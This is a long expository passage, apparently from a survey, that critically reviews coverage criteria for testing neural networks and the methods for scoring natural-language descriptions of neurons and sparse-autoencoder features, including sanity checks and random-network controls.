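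It is less clear how much of this success came from neuron coverage. In three runs on MNIST, Pei and colleagues compared the full program with a version that ignored coverage. The full program activated only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points more of the neurons and found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Its new pictures differed more from their starting points, which Pei and colleagues count as greater diversity. But pictures that are far from their starting points can still cause errors for the same reason as the others.

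Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem in which every constraint is linear. A ReLU network becomes linear only once we fix which neurons are active, because active neurons then pass on their weighted sums and inactive ones pass on zero. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, use this to build a test set step by step. ("Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic".) They run an existing input, record which neurons are active, and choose a coverage requirement that the input nearly meets. They then write the activation pattern they want as linear constraints and solve for a new input.

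For the pair $(n_{2,1}, n_{3,1})$ in the small network, starting from (0.1, 0), the task is to find an input $(a, b)$ that solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \max(|a - 0.1|,\ |b|)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & 4a + b < 0 && (n_{2,1} \text{ becomes inactive})\\
& -2b \geq 0 && (n_{2,2} \text{ keeps its sign})\\
& -a + b < 0 && (n_{2,3} \text{ stays inactive})\\
& 14b < 0 && (n_{3,1} \text{ becomes inactive})
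\end{aligned}$$

The last line is simple because only $n_{2,2}$ is still active, with an activation of $-2b$ and a weight of −7. The best solution lies just beyond (0.02, −0.08), so neither input value has to change by much more than 0.08. This solution is far closer to the starting input than (0, −1), the solution in the worked example. But $n_{2,2}$ still accounts for −1.12 of a total change of about −1.92, so using a nearby input doesn't solve the problem of assigning credit.

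If an input with the required pattern exists, linear programming finds it. Sun and colleagues found each solution in less than a second on a laptop for digit-reading networks with a few hundred neurons. The method becomes slow for larger networks. In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran it on a medium-sized network that recognises clothes, where a typical problem had more than 100,000 constraints. Ten attempts produced three new tests and raised sign-sign coverage from 0% to 0.0034%.

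For large networks, Sun and colleagues therefore use their own gradient search. They take one input $x_1$ from the data and a second input $x_2$ near it. If neurons that should have kept their signs have changed sign, the program moves $x_2$ closer to $x_1$; otherwise it moves $x_2$ further away. It adjusts the step size and stops after a set number of steps. The search works on networks with millions of neurons, but when it finds no suitable input, one may still exist.

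Both methods use the same oracle, the rule that a new input close to a correctly labelled one should get the same label. A new input that gets a different label is an adversarial example.

### What a reader can predict from the results

Sun and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST, each with three to five hidden layers and an accuracy of at least 97%. They used linear programming to build tests that reached sign-sign coverage of 86.7% to 100%. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. Coverage this high requires tests designed to achieve it. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues measured the standard test sets of five other networks and found sign-sign coverage of only 5.8% to 44.2%.

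In the 2018 paper's statistics by layer, pairs deeper in a network were harder to cover. The totals are consistent with this, since the networks with three hidden layers all reached at least 99.7%, while those with five ranged from 86.7% to 98.4%. From these results, one could reasonably predict that another network with five hidden layers would score lower than one with three.

That prediction may be more about the testing method than about the network. A pair can stay uncovered because no two inputs could cover it, or because the search began from the wrong inputs. Sun and colleagues suggest starting from a larger data set to improve coverage in deep layers, which would help only if inputs that cover the remaining pairs exist.

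Most of the adversarial examples came from tests of the middle layers, but this doesn't show that those layers cause most of the networks' errors. The paper gives each layer's share of all the adversarial examples found, not the rate per test, so a layer with more tests would tend to have a larger share. Finding an adversarial example while testing a layer also doesn't show that the layer caused the error.

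Two other results suggest that the choice of neurons mattered less than one might expect. When Sun and colleagues tested only the ten strongest connections into each neuron, coverage and the share of adversarial examples stayed about the same. This restriction saves time, but the result doesn't suggest that errors are concentrated in strong connections. On VGG16, a large network for photographs, they used arbitrary sets of neurons as the conditions, and 10.5% to 14.6% of the resulting tests were still adversarial examples. A method that works on arbitrary sets may be a good way to find bad inputs, but its success doesn't show what those neurons do.

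Pei and colleagues report the result that comes closest to understanding, in the sense of better prediction. They counted the active neurons shared by the two images in each of 200 MNIST pairs, 100 showing the same digit and 100 showing different digits. The network, LeNet-5, has 268 neurons, and an average image activated about 84. Same-digit pairs shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and different-digit pairs shared 45.9. With these averages, a reader could look at two new images and predict roughly how many active neurons they will share.

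Pei and colleagues take this as confirmation that neuron coverage estimates how many different rules a test set exercises, but it is weaker evidence than that. If each image activated a random 84 neurons, two images would share only about 26, so even images of different digits share far more active neurons than they would by chance. Many neurons are probably active for most digits. The averages also don't show which neurons distinguish a 4 from an 8, or what would happen if somebody removed one.

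Later studies tested whether coverage is useful for choosing tests, even if it explains little about neurons, and cast doubt on that use. These studies include *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022).

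## Whether neuron coverage predicts faults or better test sets

Researchers began to question neuron coverage seriously about two years after it was introduced. Programs that raised coverage had found many errors, but they were usually searching for adversarial examples at the same time. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued that this search was probably why the programs found so many errors. In a preliminary experiment, they divided the possible neuron outputs into regions, as the coverage criteria do, and found adversarial examples in almost every region, while natural inputs were very sparse. If so, a program that searches for adversarial examples will find them whether or not it covers new regions. This fits an earlier result from Pei and colleagues, whose program found more disagreements between networks when it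 ignored coverage.

### Coverage and robustness

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a much larger study. They trained 25 networks to recognise digits or small colour photographs, attacked each one in three ways, and retrained a separate copy on the adversarial examples from each attack. This gave them 100 networks and took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time. They estimated robustness mainly with the CLEVER score, an approximate lower limit on how much an input must change before the network's answer can change.

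The rank correlation between neuron coverage and this score was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage was less robust in a little under two thirds of the pairs of networks.

This is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks. Dong and colleagues used the same standard test set for every network trained on the same data, so they compared networks, not test sets. A program isn't more reliable just because a fixed set of tests runs more of its code, and there was little reason to expect a network to be more reliable because a fixed test set covers more of its neurons.

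Their second result is more relevant. They added the adversarial examples to the test set and compared the rise in coverage with the change in robustness after retraining. They found no positive correlation for any coverage criterion, so a tester who chose adversarial examples by how much they raised coverage would have had no reason to expect a more robust network.

### Raising coverage on purpose

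Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, compared test sets directly. They took sets of 100 images, balanced across the possible labels, and altered them with two standard attacks. They added a term that rewards coverage. For a network $h$ and an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, one of the attacks then looked for the change $\delta$ that solves

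$$\min_{\delta}\;\; c\,L\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big) \;+\; \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \;+\; \lambda \sum_l \mathrm{div}\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),\,U\big)$$

The first term is small when the network is wrong, and the second is small when no pixel changes much. The third, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how far the activations in each layer $l$ are from a uniform pattern $U$, in which all neurons are equally active, so reducing it tends to switch on inactive neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues made 2,095 test sets for eight networks by varying $\lambda$, the attack, the targeted layer and other settings.

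They then calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities that a test set should have. If coverage were a good goal, most of the correlations would be strongly positive, which they defined as 0.7 or more.

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance among the labels the network gives | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

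Both strong positive correlations with errors, 0.76 at an activation threshold of 0.2 and 0.75 at 0.5, came from the same small digit-reading network under the same attack. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67. So a tester could have concluded that coverage was very helpful or quite harmful, depending only on the threshold.

The labels are imbalanced because images with some labels activate more neurons than others do, so a program designed to activate more neurons pushes images towards those labels.

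The attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average with $\lambda$ at 0, and on 35% with $\lambda$ at 100,000. Part of this drop may also come from the added demand, since an attack that has to meet a second, unrelated goal will usually do worse at its first. The drop therefore suggests that coverage is a poor goal for a program that generates tests, but it doesn't show that test sets with high coverage are bad at finding errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making coverage the objective, though they don't call it useless.

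### Retraining on inputs that raise coverage

Testers usually repair the errors they find in a network by retraining it on the inputs that caused them. In 2020, Yan, Tao and colleagues tried this with DeepHunter, a program that makes random changes to pictures, such as rotating, blurring or brightening them. They kept pictures that the network misclassified and that also raised coverage, and retrained the network on larger and larger collections of them. Various measures of the network's quality did not improve steadily as coverage rose, but went up and down. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an additional set of satellite images and a larger network, they got the same result.

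In a better-controlled comparison, they also collected two groups of misclassified pictures, one that raised coverage and one that didn't, and retrained networks on each. Both groups were made with the same kinds of random change, so they differed mainly in coverage. The retrained networks showed no statistically significant difference on any of the eleven measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. A small benefit is still possible, but a tester would want a clearer one to justify the extra computation.

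Attacks that follow the network's gradients also caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter did. But retraining on those attacks didn't fix the errors DeepHunter had found, and on average made them slightly worse. This remained true when Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter to changes such as brightness and noise, which gradient attacks could in principle also make. These results are a good reason to use more than one method of finding errors, but not much of a reason to use coverage, since DeepHunter's random changes may explain the difference.

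### Neural Coverage

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), Yuan, Pang and Wang accepted that the older criteria were only weakly related to the quality of a test set. They attributed this to examining neurons one at a time, and proposed Neural Coverage, which measures how widely a whole layer's outputs spread and how they vary together.

The calculation uses covariances. If $o_i$ and $o_j$ are the outputs of two neurons and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test inputs, their covariance is

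$$\varsigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(o_i - \mathbb{E}[o_i])\,(o_j - \mathbb{E}[o_j])\big]$$

It is positive when the two outputs tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer $l$ with $m$ neurons, Neural Coverage is the average size of all these numbers, and the score for the network is the sum over its layers:

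$$\mathrm{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\varsigma_{ij}|, \qquad \mathrm{NLC} = \sum_l \mathrm{NLC}_l$$

This needs no threshold, which removes one of the problems with the older criteria. But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that it isn't a coverage criterion at all, because more tests can lower it. Suppose a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another. The average is 0 and the variance is 100. Two further tests give +5 and −5, and the variance becomes

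$$\frac{100 + 100 + 25 + 25}{4} = 62.5$$

The tester has run twice as many tests but has less coverage. This can't happen with line coverage, because a line stays covered once any test has run it.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed ignoring any input that would lower the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the program ignores the other two. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, then rises to 62.5 after the larger outputs.

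Kim and colleagues checked whether this matters in practice by shuffling standard test sets 20 times for each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. These differences are moderate, but they come only from changing the order of the tests.

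They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the score in every case, so a criterion meant to describe all the layers mostly describes one. And adding up the covariances discards the information about which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give two possible sets of covariances for three neurons:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&4\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\0&4&0\\2&0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

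In the first, the middle neuron varies with both of the others. In the second, it varies with neither, while the outer two vary with each other. The entries add up to 16 in both cases, so the score is the same.

Neural Coverage had outperformed the older criteria in its designers' experiments, but some of these experiments assumed which test sets were better. For example, Yuan and colleagues assumed that the standard test set should score higher than a set of slightly altered images on which the network's predictions stayed the same. Kim and colleagues compared two such sets on 101 mutants (networks with deliberately introduced faults). The standard images detected 44 mutants and the altered images detected 46. Although the difference is small, it shows that the altered images need not be worse. Kim and colleagues do not raise this objection to the experiments in which Neural Coverage guided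 the generation of new inputs, and they accept that it may be useful for that purpose.

### Coverage in language models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformer language models, including BERT, T5 and LLaMA. The largest model had 7 billion parameters and none was newer than 2023, so the results may not carry over to current models.

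Their main experiment tested whether coverage responds to a model's errors or only to new inputs. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 slightly altered copies. In one version, the alterations didn't change the model's answer, as when "How" became "Htow", and in the other they did, as when "medicine" became "medicwne". If coverage were sensitive to errors, it should have risen much more in the second version.

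Harmful alterations raised coverage only slightly more than harmless ones. For the encoder models, such as BERT, harmless alterations raised boundary coverage by 19.3 percentage points and harmful ones by 19.8. Across all the criteria and models, harmful alterations added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless ones according to the paper's summary, or 0.28% according to its more detailed account. Some of these differences were statistically significant, but they were too small for a tester to tell a test set full of errors from one without any.

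Coverage did much better at detecting narrow test sets. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with sets made of altered copies of a small sample. They expected the different texts to have the highest coverage and the smaller set of copies the lowest, and found this order in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion and model. They also compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 from two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations. In T5, doubling the number of texts from one category raised boundary coverage from 30.8% to 35.0%, while 5,000 texts from two categories reached 49.1%.

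The first of these tests takes its expected order from the Neural Coverage experiments, but Kim and colleagues dispute that order. They found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images gave almost the same average pattern of activations as the full set of images, so the copies may be fairly diverse in the activations they produce. But an average can hide many differences, and in Ren and colleagues' data the copies usually did produce lower coverage. The second test has a more practical weakness, which is that a tester can find a missing category by counting the labels. Coverage would be more valuable if it could reveal a gap that the labels don't show, such as a set of cow pictures in which every cow stands on grass, but the experiment didn't test this.

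Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for errors. They made 10,000 altered texts in each of five ways:

| Method | Texts that changed the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The combined search raised the share of successful texts from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which doesn't match these results.) Neuron coverage alone added 0.15 points, which could easily be chance.

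The larger gain is too big to be chance, but coverage may not be the whole cause. The random method altered only the original texts. The guided methods also altered any text that had raised coverage a second time or more, so some of their texts had probably changed more. Using three criteria at once gives a text more ways to be selected for further changes. Separating the two explanations would require a random search that altered equally many texts repeatedly.

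### Criteria based on paths and causes

Supporters of coverage can reasonably reply that the early criteria were crude. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) agree with most of the criticism and argue that a useful criterion should count the different ways a network reaches its decisions. They call their criterion neuron path coverage.

The method starts with the network's score for the predicted label and divides it among the previous layer's neurons according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input, so that the contributions in every layer add up to the original score. The neurons with the largest contributions in each layer form the input's critical decision path. A new input raises coverage if its path or the activations along it differ enough from those of the training inputs.

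Unlike the earlier researchers, Xie and colleagues checked that the neurons they were counting mattered to the network's decisions. Setting the outputs of all the neurons on a path to zero changed 98.9% of predictions on average. They also ran a more convincing test, zeroing all the neurons outside the paths instead. In a digit-reading network, where the paths contained an average of 12.8% of each layer's neurons, zeroing those neurons changed 95.8% of predictions, while zeroing all the others changed only 1.9%.

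Paths were less selective in a larger network for photographs. With the same setting, they included about half the neurons in each layer, so they don't explain a decision very specifically. Zeroing the other half changed 13.9% of predictions.

Xie and colleagues report that path coverage could distinguish test sets of the same size that contained different numbers of natural errors, meaning ordinary images that the network gets wrong. This is more useful than detecting adversarial examples, and earlier work had found that the older criteria couldn't do it. However, the favourable evidence comes from the criterion's designers. Ren and colleagues left path coverage out of their study because they considered calculating contributions impractical for testing, so their results for language models are not evidence for or against it.

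They did include a criterion based on causes, called causality-aware coverage. It measures the share of connections between neurons in neighbouring layers for which the test inputs reveal a statistical dependence between the two neurons, after allowing for the influence of others. In models like LLaMA, harmless alterations raised this coverage by 0.1 percentage points, while errors raised it by 0.6. Coverage started below 2%, so the difference is proportionally large, but it almost disappears in an average with criteria that rise by 20 points. The gap was smaller in the other two kinds of model, at 0.3 and 0.1 points, but it was statistically significant in all three. This is the best independent evidence so far that a better choice of what to count can make coverage respond to errors, though the response is still small.

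### What a coverage score measures

A coverage score measures how widely a set of inputs spreads over a particular network's activations, using a criterion that the tester chooses, such as an activation threshold. Changing the threshold can reverse which of two networks appears more thoroughly tested. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured a 7-layer network and a 54-layer network on their standard test sets. With a threshold of 0.3, coverage was 82.6% in the 7-layer network and 99.95% in the 54-layer network. With a threshold of 0.9, it was 64.3% and 20.4%, respectively.

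Low coverage can still be a useful warning. If one test set produces much lower coverage than another of the same size, in the same network and with the same settings, its inputs are probably more alike. High coverage is much weaker evidence that inputs are varied, because random noise can produce it.

These experiments scored test sets by the errors they contained, the variety of their inputs or the quality of a retrained network. None measured human understanding or required anyone to predict what a neuron would do. A coverage report wouldn't help much with such a prediction. For the imaginary "zebra neuron", it would show that some input had produced a high activation, but not whether that input was a zebra or a barcode.

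Xie and colleagues came closest when they grouped images with similar paths and noticed that the images in a group looked alike. One group of 4s, for example, contained digits that resembled 9s. This suggests that another 4 of that shape would follow a similar path. People could have tried to predict the paths of new images in this way, but the paper reports only the researchers' own impression of the groups.

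## Testing a description of what a neuron responds to

People can test a description such as "this neuron responds to zebras" by using it to predict how the neuron will respond to new pictures. Researchers first run a collection of inputs, the probing dataset, through the network and record the neuron's activation on each one. A person or a language model looks at some of these inputs and writes a description. Someone who knows only the description then predicts the activations on inputs that weren't used to write it, and a score measures how closely the predictions match the real activations.

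*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to write and test descriptions of features. The researchers sort documents into bins by how strongly each one activates a feature, with an extra bin for documents that don't activate it. The model reads snippets from 10 documents and describes the feature in at most 20 words. It then uses the description to guess the bins of 50 documents. The score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the real bins.

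### From labelled pictures to language models

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 19 studies that score descriptions into one mathematical form. An early and influential one is Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017. They collected pictures with labels showing which pixels belong to which concept, and compared those pixels with the places where a filter was highly active. If $A$ is the set of highly active pixels and $C$ the set of pixels with a given label, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

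$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Suppose a filter is highly active on 100 pixels, 80 of them on dogs, and dogs cover 120 pixels. The overlap is 80 pixels and the union is 140, so "dog" scores 80/140, or 0.57. The concept with the highest score becomes the description, so the description can only be a concept that somebody has labelled. If the labels include zebras but not stripes or barcodes, the imaginary "zebra neuron" will get the wrong name again.

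In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI did away with the fixed list. They had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A language model then read each description and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of some test texts. The score was the correlation between the predictions $\hat a$ and the real activations $a$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

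The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 if the two are unrelated. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) sampled 400 of these neurons and found an average score of 0.160. For a neuron with that score, the predictions account for less than 3% of the variance in its activations.

Some descriptions scored much higher, but Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found high error rates even for those that Bills and colleagues were most confident in. Their paper, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used a stricter test, which took each description to mean that the neuron becomes active on all texts that refer to a concept, and only on those. They also found that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. A description can do well on one test and badly on the other because the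 tests penalise different mistakes.

### The "pets" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". A description's recall is the share of the activating pictures that fit it, and its precision is the share of the pictures fitting it that activate the neuron.

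| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet", because recall doesn't count the three animals that leave the neuron inactive. "Dog" has perfect precision, because precision doesn't count the cat. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for both "animal" and "dog".

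In perhaps the most common test of a description, researchers show people the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only recall. The biologist who looked at twenty zebra photographs did this informally, and the description "animal" would have passed her test as easily as "zebra".

But a better score can't make up for pictures missing from the dataset. If the dataset contained only the two dogs and the cat, "animal" would get a perfect IoU too.

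### Missing labels and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks for scores. Both begin with a neuron and the labels that describe it best. The missing labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random wrong labels until there are about twice as many labels, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

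This is harder than it sounds when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose it is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000:

| Score | Correct labels | 5 labels missing | 10 extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.95% | 99.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 100% | 75% | 99.95% |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy hardly changes in either test, because nearly all the inputs neither activate the neuron nor fit the description, and each of these counts as a success. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on activating and non-activating inputs. It falls when labels are missing, but ten mistakes among the 9,990 inactive inputs barely change it. IoU excludes inputs that neither activate the neuron nor fit the description, so their number doesn't affect the score.

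Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons in every test. Of 18 scores, only five passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity, which treats the activations and the labels as two directions and measures the angle between them
- AUPRC, which combines precision and recall over all possible activation thresholds
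- IoU
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall

In the extra labels test, recall never fell, and AUC fell for only 59% of the real neurons. AUC is the chance that a description ranks a random activating input above a random inactive one.

Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample, but Bills and colleagues had used "top-and-random" sampling, which mixes the most strongly activating texts with random ones. With 25 of each, correlation fell for only 60% of the real neurons in the extra labels test. This is because 25 random inputs are too few to reliably show that a description is too broad. If a neuron is active on 0.2% of inputs, a description twice as broad as it should be is wrong on another 0.2%, and the chance that 25 random inputs include one of those mistakes is about 5%. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why descriptions with high correlations did so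 badly in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which used F1.

Testing a description on inputs generated to match it can miss other things that activate the neuron. If someone tests the description "dog" on a neuron that responds to pets by generating pictures of dogs, all of them will activate it, and the tester won't discover that cats do too.

A good score must pass these checks, but a score that fails one may still be useful for some purposes. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score separates right descriptions from wrong ones for neurons whose function is known, such as the output neuron for a particular label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation did best with 0.877, and rank correlation did worst with 0.085. But precision, which fails the missing labels test, got 0.804, close to the 0.814 for IoU and F1. Precision may do well here because few of the wrong descriptions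 in the test are narrower versions of the right one.

The 2026 text-detection pipeline still uses rank correlation. This is defensible because it takes documents from every bin, which avoids the large number of inactive inputs that make rank correlation unreliable on an ordinary sample. The pipeline could still miss when a description is too broad, as top-and-random sampling does.

### Comparing with a random network

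A good score on a trained network doesn't show that the description captures something the network learned. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Maps of the pixels that supposedly matter to a decision can look just as plausible after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Methods for finding circuits or features also find them in random networks. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive, and did better than chance.

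The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised networks and checking whether the trained network does better. If it does better than all 20 of 20 randomised copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. A researcher can also randomise a single block instead of the whole network, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version, depending on which alternative explanation needs ruling out.

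Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported the original experiment on features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In one kind of copy, the random weights in each matrix had the same mean and variance as the original weights. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder.

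Fuzzing scores a description by giving Llama texts with some tokens marked and having it classify whether those tokens fit the description. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped, while the randomised versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one.

A further control shows that the test can detect meaningless features. In the trained model, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's encoding with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared. Scores for this control were close to chance. In layers 0 and 4 of the largest model, for example, four sampled features from the control scored between 0.464 and 0.565, while four from the ordinary trained model scored between 0.841 and 0.993.

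Many of the descriptions of random networks are probably correct. A random network still gives the word "small" the same encoding whenever it appears, and some of that signal persists through the layers. One feature from a randomised network was most active on the word "small", and Llama described it as responding to adjectives of size. Someone who knew this could predict many of the feature's activations, and so would understand that component in a modest sense. But it would be wrong to infer that training had produced the feature.

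Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer. Two sampled features in layer 0 had values of 0.009 and 0.050, and two in layer 24 had 0.738 and 0.448. In the randomised models, the spread stayed low. Some features of the trained model had both a wide spread and a good description, as one would expect if they responded to a meaning rather than a word.

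Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 200 features of Gemma 2 2B and used each one to decide which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of the texts did. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.88 for one whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 0.87.)

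This control was only partly random. The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so a direction of length 1 could have a learned part of length up to 0.6. Training could also freely adjust the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and that is what the descriptions describe. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Their results support their conclusion that a high score doesn't prove a feature is a real unit of the network, but they don't show that random features are as easy to describe as learned ones.

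### Scoring well without reading the description

Another control is to check whether someone could get a good score without the description. Chen did this for Neuronpedia, a website that stores descriptions of features and the results of fuzzing tests. A typical test on the site has twenty examples that activate the feature and five that don't, each with some tokens marked.

The software that made these tests put more marks on the inactive examples than on the active ones, with an average of 3.6 against 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that is given the number of marks on the inactive examples and answers "yes" to any example with a different number. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the descriptions got 0.838. A second rule, which doesn't need the number in advance, got 0.902 on 500 new features, where the language models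 got 0.844.

The score of 0.838 is not reliable evidence about the descriptions on its own, since it's possible to score higher without them. This doesn't show that the language models were counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that marks didn't reveal the answer, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001.

The data from Bills and colleagues contain a similar clue. Each neuron's file begins with the five texts that activated the neuron most strongly. A rule that predicts high activation for those five texts and none for the others gets an average correlation of 0.227. The predictions based on GPT-4's descriptions got 0.160, although the model that made them didn't see the order of the texts.

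A fairer comparison uses the wrong description. Chen cut new passages from web texts at random positions, so that position gave no clue to the activations, and had two models predict the activations of 49 features of GPT-2 small. Each model made one set of predictions with the real descriptions and another after Chen had shuffled the descriptions among the features:

| Predictions by | Real description | Shuffled description |
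|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given answers | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

These are average correlations. Nearly all of the predictive power disappears with the wrong description, so the right one must contain information about the feature. This is better evidence of understanding than any of the higher scores above. But that understanding is far from complete, since even a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation in activations unexplained. GPT-2 small is a very small and old model, so the result may not carry over to features of current models.

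### What statistical guarantees cover

A description could pass even a well-designed test because of a lucky choice of inputs. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) calculates how large this effect can be.

They consider methods like Network Dissection, which choose the best description from a list $C$. If the $n$ inputs in the probing dataset are a random sample, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the measured accuracy of every description on the list is within

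$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over the whole population of inputs. The number of descriptions matters because a longer list gives more chances for one of them to do well by luck. It also follows that the true accuracy of the description with the highest measured accuracy is at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of the best one on the list.

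For a list of 1,198 descriptions, the size Yan and colleagues use, with 10,000 pictures and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.023, so the chosen description is at most 4.6 percentage points less accurate than the best. But being close to the best accuracy doesn't ensure that a description is good, because accuracy fails both sanity checks. For example, the description "nothing" is 99.9% accurate for a neuron that is active on 10 inputs in 10,000.

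With IoU, $n$ counts only the inputs on which the neuron is active or the description applies. If there are 100 of these for each description, $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.23, and the chosen description could have an IoU 0.46 below the best. Reducing $\varepsilon$ back to 0.023 would take 10,000 such inputs, or about a million pictures in total if they stay equally rare. Accuracy has the tighter bound because it also counts the easy cases, where the neuron is inactive and the description doesn't apply, but including them makes it a poor score.

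The bound applies to the choice among the listed descriptions, for inputs from the same source as the sample. It doesn't show that the best description on the list is a good one. If a neuron responds to sharp stripes, but the list has "zebra" and not "sharp stripes", the method can correctly find that "zebra" is the best available. The bound also assumes the labels are correct, so it doesn't account for labelling errors.

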